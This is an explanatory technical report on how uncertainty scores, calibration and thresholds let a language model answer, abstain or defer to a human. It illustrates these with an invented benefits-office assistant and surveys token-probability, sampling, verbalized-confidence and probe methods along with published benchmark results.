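# Using uncertainty scores to decide when a language model should answer, abstain or defer to a human

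## What it means for a language model to answer, abstain or defer

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. It replies fluently to almost any question, whether the reply is right or wrong. Developers can therefore add an uncertainty score and a rule for using it. The score is a number meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong ("confidence" is the same measure with the sign reversed). The rule uses the score to determine whether the system gives the answer, abstains (withholds it) or defers (passes the question to someone else, here a human).

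Suppose a benefits office has an assistant on its website that can answer a question, abstain, or defer to a case worker. Claimants type in about 200 questions a day, and the case workers have time for about fifty of them. One claimant, who gets help with her rent, has been offered twelve hours of work a week in a shop and asks whether she would lose that help if she accepted. If the assistant wrongly answers that she would keep it, she may take the job and end up owing the office money. If it abstains when its answer would have been right, she waits or asks a neighbour. If it defers to a case worker, she will probably get a good answer, but another claimant will wait longer.

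The office is invented, but the situation is common enough. Some American states are rolling out chatbots that answer eligibility questions about Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) quotes advocates who see little evidence of safeguards. In June 2026 the best model on the first version of Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) correctly answered 71.7% of questions about SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. In Britain, GOV.UK Chat answers questions from published government guidance. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* describes a test by the tax expert Dan Neidle, who asked whether a £1,000 rise on an income of £99,000 would affect his tax-free childcare. The chatbot replied that the scheme had no upper income limit. In fact people lose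 eligibility at £100,000, and a good rule would have held back an answer like this.

### Tokens and their probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, chunks of text that may be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and its answer so far. The system then picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It stops when it picks a special token that marks the end.

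Suppose the reply to the claimant is "You may keep it", that each word is one token, and that the four probabilities were 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Multiplying them gives about 0.39 (leaving out the end token). In general, for a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

This product is the sequence probability. It measures how likely the model was to write exactly these words, not how likely they are to be true. If the office changed an earnings limit after the model's training, the model can still assign a probability of 0.95 to the old figure. Many uncertainty scores are used in the hope that answers with a higher sequence probability also tend to be more likely to be true.

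Shen (2026) notes in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that deployed systems often do not expose token probabilities, and instead asks the model to write a confidence from 0 to 100 next to its answer.

### Abstaining, refusing and deferring

The literature uses "abstain" to mean several things. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as any refusal to answer and sorts the cases by cause. The question may be ambiguous or unanswerable, the model may not be confident enough, or an answer may conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. In the survey's scheme, the designer supplies a function for each cause: $a(x)$ for whether the question has an answer, $c(x,y)$ for confidence in the answer $y$, and $h$ for the fit with human values. The system withholds the answer completely if any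 of these is zero. An uncertainty score can serve as $c$ but should not be used as $h$.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) uses pairs of questions that share a template and differ in one slot. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous, and its counterpart adds a year to identify the film. "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" asks about a book that does not exist, while its counterpart asks about *Pride and Prejudice*. The last pair contrasts a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock with a request for one on planning a week's meals. A model may be able to write an entirely accurate lock-picking tutorial, so if it should decline, it should do so regardless of its confidence. This report therefore distinguishes *refusing* a harmful request from *abstaining* when the answer is too likely to be wrong.

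The kinds of abstention are less distinct inside the model. For each kind, Itai and colleagues took 64 pairs of examples, computed the average difference in the model's internal activations between the two halves of each pair, and added that difference back in while the model answered new questions. Pushing a 4-billion-parameter model towards one kind of abstention also changed how often it abstained for other reasons. This evidence comes from small models, and larger ones may differ, but it is some reason to put the check for harm and the rule for uncertainty in separate components instead of leaving both to the model.

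GOV.UK Chat handles inappropriate questions separately from questions on which guidance is thin. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), one guardrail blocks inappropriate questions before the model writes anything and another checks the response afterwards. When guidance is thin, the system's developers prefer a partial answer or no answer to a misleading one. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that some users in an early pilot got no answer because of how they had phrased their question. The team then had the system ask a clarifying question, which they found better for ambiguous questions than not answering. The claimant with the shop job may also need a clarifying question if the rules differ between two kinds of help with rent.

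A model that defers passes the question to a caseworker, whereas one that abstains leaves it with the claimant. The caseworker's time and mistakes then become part of the system's performance. Caseworkers do make mistakes, and *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes them often guiding clients through a dozen or more complex programmes, with eligibility rules that can be hard to understand. At the time of its pilots, GOV.UK Chat could abstain but could not defer. Some users wanted an adviser with access to their personal information, and the Government Digital Service listed a handover to departmental staff as longer-term work.

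### From the answer to the action

The model first writes an answer to the claimant's question. A scoring procedure then gives the answer an uncertainty score, say 2.3, which by itself means nothing to the office's staff. Calibration converts this score into an estimated probability that the answer is wrong. The office has a calibration set, a collection of past questions with known answers, and about one in five of the answers that scored near 2.3 was wrong, so 2.3 becomes 0.20. The rule compares 0.20 with a threshold, the value at which it switches from answering to abstaining or deferring. If the office has set the threshold at 0.15, the question goes to a case worker. If the estimate had been 0.08, the claimant would have seen the answer at once.

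Shen built this whole chain for multiple-choice questions, using eleven small models, 200 calibration questions per task and a human as the last step.

Two numbers describe how such a rule performs. *Coverage* is the share of questions that the system answers itself. If the assistant answers 150 of the day's 200 questions and passes on fifty, its coverage is 75%. *Selective risk* is the error rate among the questions that it answers itself. If 12 of those 150 answers are wrong, the selective risk is 8%, whatever becomes of the other fifty. For $N$ questions with uncertainty scores $u_i$ and a threshold $\tau$,

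$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{|\{i : u_i \le \tau\}|}{N}, \qquad \text{selective risk}(\tau) = \frac{|\{i : u_i \le \tau \text{ and answer } i \text{ is wrong}\}|}{|\{i : u_i \le \tau\}|}.$$

The second quantity has no value when the system answers nothing.

A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is any good, lowers risk as well. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. Its error rate was about 6.5% when it classified every test image, and 0.92% when it classified only the 78.6% on which it was most confident. An operator can fix the highest tolerable risk and maximize coverage, or fix the lowest tolerable coverage and minimize risk (*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, 2024). The benefits office, with its fifty slots a day, more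 or less has to do the second.

According to published figures, GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope, and the Government Digital Service, which built it, rates 90% of its answers as accurate. These figures correspond only roughly to a coverage of 88% and a selective risk of 10%, because the agency does not state that both come from the same questions, and an answer it rates "inaccurate" often covers only part of what the user asked.

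### Calibrated scores and scores that rank

Coverage and selective risk are properties of a score combined with a threshold. Two other properties belong to the score alone, and people often confuse them with each other.

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the assistant is well calibrated and estimates a 0.20 chance of error for each of fifty answers, about ten should be wrong.

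*Discrimination* is how well an uncertainty score ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the score's scale. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If two right answers score 0.1 and 0.4 and two wrong ones score 0.3 and 0.6, the right answer has the lower score in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Scores assigned at random give 0.5 on average.

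A score can have either property without the other. The example below lists ten invented answers from the benefits assistant, seven right and three wrong. Each answer has two uncertainty scores, both meant to give the chance that it is wrong.

| Answer | Marked | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 2 | right | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 4 | right | 0.30 | 0.06 |
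| 5 | right | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 7 | right | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 8 | right | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 10 | right | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Score A gives each of these ten answers a 30% chance of error, and three of them are wrong, so it is perfectly calibrated on this set. But it is useless for deciding which of them to accept, because every correct answer has the same score as every wrong one. The AUROC is therefore 0.5, and any threshold accepts either all ten answers or none.

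Score B ranks the answers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. A threshold of 0.075 lets through the seven right answers and stops the three wrong ones, for a coverage of 70% and a selective risk of zero. But the scores are far too low as error probabilities, averaging 0.055 when the true error rate is 0.30. An office that set the threshold at 0.10, expecting at most one error in ten, would send out all ten answers, including the three wrong ones.

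Calibration can fix B's fault but not A's. As Shen puts it, "Calibration supplies semantics, not discrimination." With enough questions whose answers are known, the office can measure how often answers that B scores at 0.08 are correct, and relabel the score to match. Relabelling doesn't help A, because it moves all ten answers together.

Real models can be in A's position. Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the smallest models in Shen's study, answered 33.7% of a set of grade-school science questions correctly. After calibration, its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by only 0.022 on average, but its AUROC was 0.522. A more accurate model does not necessarily do better. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of the same questions correctly, with an AUROC of 0.509. Small models wrote out these confidences in words, which is a weak kind of score, and the best AUROC in the study was about 0.66. Geifman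 and El-Yaniv pointed out that ranking matters for the threshold itself, not calibration. Calibration matters when a person has to read the number or choose a threshold based on what the number means.

### Where the idea comes from

The option of not answering is much older than language models. Chow (1957), working on machines that read characters, gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and looked for the system that performed best under those weights. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), derived the best rejection rule and the general relation between the error rate and the reject rate. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the rule as rejecting an input when the probability of its most likely label is below a threshold that depends on the penalty for a rejection.

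Chow assumed that those probabilities were fully known. In practice, classifiers only estimate them, and the estimates can fail for different reasons. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs that could reasonably take more than one label, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike anything in the training data. The claimant's assistant faces ambiguity in the unclear question and novelty in the rule that changed last month.

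El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the field its current name and made the trade-off between risk and coverage its central subject. They also proved that, even with noise-free data, a learner choosing among linear classifiers (those that divide inputs by a flat boundary) can sometimes guarantee zero errors only by rejecting every input. Geifman and El-Yaniv then applied the approach to deep neural networks, with a method that finds a threshold for the error rate the user chooses. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, count both Chow's 1970 paper and Geifman and El-Yaniv's among the forerunners of work on language models.

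All of these classifiers picked a label from a fixed list, whereas a language model may write an answer of three words or three hundred. Many uncertainty scores rise or fall with the length of the answer, regardless of its quality. A system that uses a single threshold can therefore give a wrong answer, or withhold a correct one, because of its length.

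## How a model's uncertainty is scored

The benefits office can score the answer "You may keep it" in several ways. It can use the probabilities of the answer's tokens, have the model answer the same question several more times and compare the results, ask the model how sure it is, or train a small classifier on the model's internal activations. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) groups scores into three levels by how much computing they need. The lowest level needs at most one extra call to the model, the middle level needs several, and the highest requires training a model or keeping several running. The methods also differ in the access they need. Anyone who runs a model with published parameters can read its probabilities and activations, but a customer who rents a model over the internet may receive only text.

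### Token probabilities

The simplest score is the sequence probability with its sign reversed, usually on a logarithmic scale:

$$U_{\text{seq}}(x,y) = -\log P(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. For "You may keep it", with its sequence probability of about 0.39, the score is 0.94. No token can lower the total, so long answers tend to score as more uncertain than short ones. The per-token average divides by the number of tokens:

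$$U_{\text{avg}}(x,y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

In this example, the average negative log-probability per token, $U_{\text{avg}}$, is 0.24. Its exponential is the perplexity, 1.27, which ranks answers in the same order. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) uses $1 - e^{-U_{\text{avg}}}$, which lies between 0 and 1 and is 0.21 here.

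Both scores ignore the tokens that the system could have picked but didn't. Mean token entropy includes them. At each step it measures how widely the model spread its probability over the whole vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$, and then it averages over the steps:

$$U_{\text{ent}}(x,y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If "may" had a probability of 0.6 and "cannot" had the other 0.4, the entropy at that step would be 0.67. If forty harmless alternatives shared the 0.4 equally, the entropy would be 2.15. The claimant should worry far more about the first case, even though its entropy is lower.

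All three scores take almost no extra computation, because the system already computes the probabilities as it writes. Old answers can be scored too. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) ran stored responses back through the models that had written them to recover the token probabilities.

The model assigns these probabilities to exact wordings, so it might give nearly all its probability to answers saying that the rent help continues, but split it among a dozen phrasings that each look doubtful. Claim-conditioned probability partly corrects for this by using a second model to check whether the likely alternatives to a token would change the claim or only its phrasing. In the tests by Agnimo and colleagues, it was among the most dependable scores, but it ranked answers much as plain sequence probability did, with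 a rank correlation of at least 0.78.

### Agreement among repeated answers

When the system picks its tokens at random, the same question can produce different answers. Agreement scores take advantage of this. The system draws $K$ answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$, finds the most common one, $\hat a$, and computes its share:

$$\text{SC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat a].$$

Researchers call this share self-consistency and use $1-\text{SC}$ as the uncertainty score. It can be computed from the text alone, but it is coarse. With five samples, the share can only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so the office has few places to set a threshold.

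Counting identical answers works for numbers and multiple-choice letters but not for sentences. One way round this is to have a second model rate the similarity $w_{ij}$ of every pair of answers, from 0 to 1. The score known as Deg is then one minus the average similarity,

$$U_{\text{Deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} w_{ij}.$$

A related score, EigV, treats the similarities between answers as a network and uses the network's eigenvalues to estimate how many clusters of meaning the answers form. It does this without assigning each answer to a single cluster.

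Generating five samples takes about five times as much computation as generating one answer. This is tolerable for short replies but less so for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*.

### Semantic entropy

To measure semantic entropy, the system samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups. Kuhn and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues used it in a 2024 *Nature* paper to detect made-up answers.

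Suppose the assistant answers the claimant's question about her rent help five times.

| Sample | Answer | Sequence probability | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | You would lose it | 0.20 | A |
| 2 | The help would stop | 0.12 | A |
| 3 | No, it would end | 0.08 | A |
| 4 | You may keep it | 0.39 | B |
| 5 | It would go down | 0.05 | C |

Answers are grouped by entailment, which is whether one sentence follows from another. "You would lose it" and "The help would stop" follow from each other, so they share a group. Sample 5 gets its own group because help can go down without stopping. A smaller language model trained to judge entailment makes these decisions. Checking all ten pairs of the five answers in both directions takes up to twenty calls to this model.

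Group A has three of the five samples, and the others have one each. The discrete version of the score uses those shares:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{C} p(C)\log p(C) = -(0.6\log 0.6 + 0.2\log 0.2 + 0.2\log 0.2) \approx 0.95.$$

Five answers with one meaning would give 0, and five different meanings would give $\log 5 \approx 1.61$. If the office can see the token probabilities, it can weight the groups by them instead:

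$$p(C) = \frac{\sum_{y \in C} P(y \mid x)}{\sum_{\text{all sampled } y} P(y \mid x)}.$$

The groups then have shares of 0.48, 0.46 and 0.06, and the entropy is 0.88. "You may keep it" is by far the most probable single sentence in the table, but the three sentences saying that the help would end are slightly more probable combined, which sequence probability alone would not show.

The entropy is a score for the question, based on the whole spread of answers, so all five samples get 0.95, including the lone "You may keep it". Agreement gives each answer its own score, which is 0.6 for the answer that the help would end and only 0.2 for the answer that she keeps it. If the system shows one answer but scores the question, it should at least check that the answer comes from the largest group. Semantic density, a later variant, scores a particular answer by how close the other samples are to it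 in meaning.

Long answers are harder to score because two three-paragraph letters almost never mean exactly the same thing, so every sample would form its own group. The usual workaround is to split the letter into claims, write questions that each claim should answer, sample answers to those questions and average their entropies. *SeSE* (2025) notes that this adds assumptions and takes more computation as the number of samples grows.

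### Asking the model

The office could also have the model write its confidence next to the answer, as Shen did. Del and colleagues did the same and divided the number by 100. With several samples they averaged the stated confidences $c_i$ of those that gave the most common answer:

$$\text{VC} = \frac{1}{|\{i : a_i = \hat a\}|}\sum_{i : a_i = \hat a} c_i.$$

If token probabilities are available, one written number can give more detail. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the probability $P(d)$ of each digit from 0 to 9 at the place where the model writes its confidence, and computes

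$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right).$$

Suppose a model writes "9" after giving that digit a probability of 0.7 and "6" a probability of 0.3. The written digit alone would give a score of 0.95. The formula averages the scores for both digits, weighted by their probabilities, and gives 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.86.

Models also express doubt in phrases such as "probably" or "I am not very sure", which must be converted into numbers before a rule can use them. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists three ways to do this: values that people have assigned to each phrase, a mapping learned from a small calibration set, or another language model that judges the phrase in context. Using a fixed value for each phrase is risky. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models rank such words in much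 the same order as people do but do not attach well-calibrated probabilities to them.

Stated confidence takes little compute to obtain, and the office's staff can read it directly. Its main defect is that it often hardly varies. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the small model Gemma 3 4B gave its top level of confidence on 97.7% of the test questions and got 57.2% of them right. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, compared with 0.701 for the entropy of its token probabilities on the same questions. Long tasks don't clearly improve self-assessment either. Lin and colleagues ran four models as agents that acted over up to fifty steps, and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

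A related method asks for a verdict. The system shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and takes the probability of the token "True":

$$U_{\text{P(True)}}(x,y) = 1 - p(\text{"True"} \mid x, y, \text{the true-or-false question}).$$

Kadavath and colleagues popularized this score, P(True), in 2022. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) tested a version of it on GPT-3 with arithmetic problems such as 952 − 55. An advantage of P(True) is that it can handle questions with several correct answers, because the existence of other correct answers does not lower the probability of "True".

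P(True) needs one short extra call and access to token probabilities. The judgement, like the answer, can be wrong. Ou and colleagues found that stated confidence and P(True) worked better on the Qwen3 models than on the Llama 3.2 models, and better on the larger models within each family. That makes sense if both scores depend on how well a model can check its own work.

### Probes on internal activations

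While a model processes an answer, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations or hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers and predicts whether the answer is wrong. In its simplest form,

$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h^{(l,t)} + b),$$

where $h^{(l,t)}$ is the list of activations at layer $l$ and token $t$, the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training on answers already marked right or wrong, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

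How well a probe works depends a good deal on which layer it reads. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that on Gemma 3 4B, a probe on the first layer reached an AUROC of 0.619 and one on a middle layer reached 0.837. The same model's stated confidence was close to chance, so its activations carried information about errors that its stated confidence did not reflect.

Once trained, a probe adds almost no computation to each answer. To train one, the office must grade hundreds or thousands of answers and have access to the model's internals. The probe may also be less reliable on other subjects, because one trained on housing questions may have learned something specific to housing. Tan, Sun and colleagues trained probes for Mistral-12B on science questions and tested them on trivia. On errors that varied between samples, the AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.91 for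 a probe trained on trivia.

Another type of score measures how unusual an answer's activations are compared with a reference collection, on the theory that errors have unusual activations. This approach has performed badly. Agnimo and colleagues found two such scores among the worst five in ten of their twelve combinations of model and task. They suggest that made-up answers need not have unusual activations, because they come from the same model as any other answer.

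A classifier can also use token probabilities as its input. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, recorded how uncertainty changed while five small models worked through problems, and summarized each record in 30 numbers, such as its slope. Uncertainty fell more steeply in reasoning chains that ended in a right answer. For the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, a classifier using these numbers predicted which answers to school mathematics problems were correct with an AUROC of 0.807. With the same method and model, the AUROC on a set of logic puzzles was 0.519.

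### How the scores compare

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen uncertainty scores on GPT-4.1, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-14B. They discarded the most uncertain answers first, up to three quarters of the total, and measured how much the quality of the remaining answers improved. On their scale, 0 matches random discarding and 1 matches a perfect ranking. The results are averages over the five models.

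| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Per-token average | 0.556 | 0.372 | 0.415 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
| Deg | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

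On well-formed questions with one right answer, most of the scores perform similarly. Semantic entropy beats plain sequence probability by 0.009, but it requires several more answers per question and the entailment checks. Stated confidence ranks second in this table on those questions, but last by a wide margin when several answers are right.

Ou and colleagues ranked the scores differently. They tested sixteen scores on small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models that had to answer immediately, without reasoning first, and averaged each score's rank over seven measures. Deg and EigV came first, followed by sequence probability and then the scores based on self-assessment. The gaps between scores were again often small. On Qwen3-1.7B's answers to trivia questions, thirteen of the sixteen scores had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.72. On school mathematics, fourteen were below 0.5, though the margins of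 error were several points.

Which score works best seems to depend more on the kind of question than on the model. Agnimo and colleagues ranked 46 scores on three older models, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2, and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Average agreement between models on the same task was 0.30 to 0.71, depending on the task, but between tasks on the same model it was only 0.09 to 0.13. A score that did best on trivia is therefore not a safe choice for questions about rent. The office has to compare scores on its own questions, and sequence probability is a sensible baseline because it takes almost no extra computation and is hard to beat by much.

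Reasoning models may benefit more from combining self-consistency with stated confidence. Del and colleagues tested the simple average of the two scores on gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B across 17 tasks. In mathematics, the average reached an AUROC of 0.842 with two samples, compared with 0.814 for stated confidence alone and 0.794 for self-consistency alone, each with eight samples. Law, the subject closest to the work of a benefits office, was among the hardest. Stated confidence from one sample had an AUROC of 0.574 in law, and the average with two samples had 0.654.

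More elaborate combinations have a worse record than a plain average. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) fitted a combination of six signals on one mathematics benchmark and applied it to four others, where on average it did no better than agreement alone. The fitted weights may have matched the first benchmark too closely, a problem a plain average avoids because it has no weights to fit.

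Nearly all these models are small, and even GPT-4.1 is well behind the leading systems of 2026. It is an open question how the families would rank on those systems.

### When the model repeats the same mistake

Agreement scores can show that a model lacks the right answer only if its guesses vary between samples. A model trained before the office changed its earnings limit may give the old figure in all five samples, so agreement is perfect and semantic entropy is zero even though the figure is wrong.

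Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested whether models repeat their wrong answers. For each question a model got wrong when it always picked the most probable token, they sampled fifteen more answers. They called the error self-consistent if all fifteen meant the same as the first answer, and inconsistent otherwise. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Larger models therefore make fewer errors overall, but sampling can't reveal a larger share of the errors they do make.

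They then tested how well each family of scores separates right answers from each kind of error. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers to science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-12B) and two question sets (science and trivia).

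| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe trained on the same set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails to detect self-consistent errors almost by definition. The samples agree on such an error, so its entropy is at or near zero, and a right answer can hardly score lower. The other rows are more informative because token probability and the probes also got worse, though nothing in the definition forces them to. The probes still did far better than chance, which suggests that the activations differ somewhat between a repeated error and a right answer.

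The last row uses the fact that different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model process the first one's answer, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined the two results:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\, s_{\text{first model}} + \lambda\, s_{\text{second model}},$$

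with $\lambda$ chosen on held-out questions. For Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, a second model with only 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC from 0.825 to between 0.836 and 0.845, and Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.879. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) likewise finds that a comparison with other models helps most where one model's own answers already agree. Two models trained before the earnings limit changed could still share the old figure, and then only a look at the current guidance would help.

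Some developers of sampling scores deliberately exclude wrong answers that a model repeats consistently. *UMPIRE* (Lau, Dao and colleagues, 2026) presents a score for models that also take images, audio and video. It explicitly excludes these consistent errors and targets arbitrary ones that change from sample to sample. That limit is reasonable for a research paper, but an office that adopts such a score needs a separate check for consistent errors.

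### What reasoning does to agreement and probability

Tan and colleagues left the cause of self-consistent errors open. Althoubi tested whether the chain of reasoning itself contributes to them. Reasoning models usually differ from ordinary ones in many other ways, such as training data and size, which makes the effect of reasoning hard to isolate. Qwen3 avoids this problem because the same weights can run with reasoning switched on or off. Althoubi ran the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions both ways on five benchmarks, three of competition mathematics and two of multiple-choice questions. Including four other models used for comparison, the experiment produced 74,944 sampled answers, eight per problem.

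For each problem with $n$ wrong answers, of which $n_a$ gave the particular answer $a$, he computed the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random are the same:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

If six samples are wrong, four with one answer and two with another, $C$ is $(12+2)/30$, or about 0.47. Six different wrong answers would give 0.

With reasoning on, this chance was higher in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks). The median increase was 0.133, with a range of 0.035 to 0.431. On one mathematics benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model produced 339 distinct answers with reasoning on and 522 with it off.

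A reasoning model solves the easier problems, so its remaining errors could come from a harder set. To test whether this explained the result, Althoubi repeated the analysis on problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. One comparison had too few such problems, and the other nine all showed an increase, with a median of 0.124. Several of the individual differences are uncertain, and the ten comparisons are not fully independent, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any single figure.

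Agreement is still useful for reasoning models. With reasoning on, the smaller model's agreement had an AUROC of 0.918 on the benchmark with 500 mathematics problems and 0.805 on the other four benchmarks, compared with 0.952 and 0.869 with reasoning off. Reasoning also reduced the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 0.369 to 0.136. The office would see fewer wrong answers from a reasoning model, but the samples would more often be unanimous when the answer was wrong.

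Althoubi fitted a formula that predicts whether an answer is right from six signals, including the log-probability of the final answer's tokens. In the 8-billion-parameter model, that signal had a weight of +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. A more probable answer therefore counted as evidence of being right with reasoning off and of being wrong with it on, even though the model was the same. He attributes this to the chain of reasoning settling the answer before the model writes it. The probability of the final tokens then reflects how firmly the chain settled on an answer, even if that answer is wrong.

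The weight measures what answer probability adds once the formula has taken the five other signals into account, not how well that probability ranks answers on its own. Althoubi claims the reversal only for the smaller model. The 32-billion-parameter model had a negative weight in both modes, −0.379 with reasoning on and −0.080 with it off. However, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that reasoning changes how reliable token-level scores are in models that take images as well as text. The office would be prudent to recheck the direction of a probability score whenever it changes the model or switches reasoning on.

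### Missing knowledge and ambiguous questions

A question may get a high uncertainty score because the model lacks the rule needed to answer it or because the question has more than one meaning, so the office can't decide what to do next from the score alone. Machine-learning researchers call uncertainty from gaps in the model's knowledge epistemic, and uncertainty in the task or the data aleatoric. They usually class ambiguity as aleatoric, but it doesn't fit perfectly because aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible, and the claimant can clear up an ambiguous question in one sentence.

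Goloburda and colleagues sort the cases by what the system should do. If the question is clear and the model lacks the answer, the system should abstain or look the answer up, and the benefits office could also defer to a human. If the question is ambiguous, the system should ask the person what she meant. If the question has several right answers, the system can give any one of them. For example, a claimant who asks for one document that would prove her address may get "a bank statement" from one sample and "a gas bill" from the next, so semantic entropy is high even though both answers are fine.

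To test this, they wrote 539 sets of three questions. Each set had a version with a single right answer, a version with several, and a version with so much context removed that nobody could answer it without clarification. On this last, ambiguous version, a model's response counted as correct only if it asked for clarification. The results are in the second and third columns of figures in the comparison of scores above. All sixteen scores did worse when something other than missing knowledge was involved. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), which considers the problem in medical question answering, also describes ordinary scores as getting markedly worse when queries are ambiguous.

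One way to separate the two sources is to write out the possible readings of a question and answer each of them. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) does this by generating clarifications $c$ of the question $x$ and splitting the total entropy of the answer in two:

$$H(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[H(y \mid x, c)\big]}_{\text{doubt that remains within each reading}} + \underbrace{I(y; c \mid x)}_{\text{disagreement between readings}}.$$

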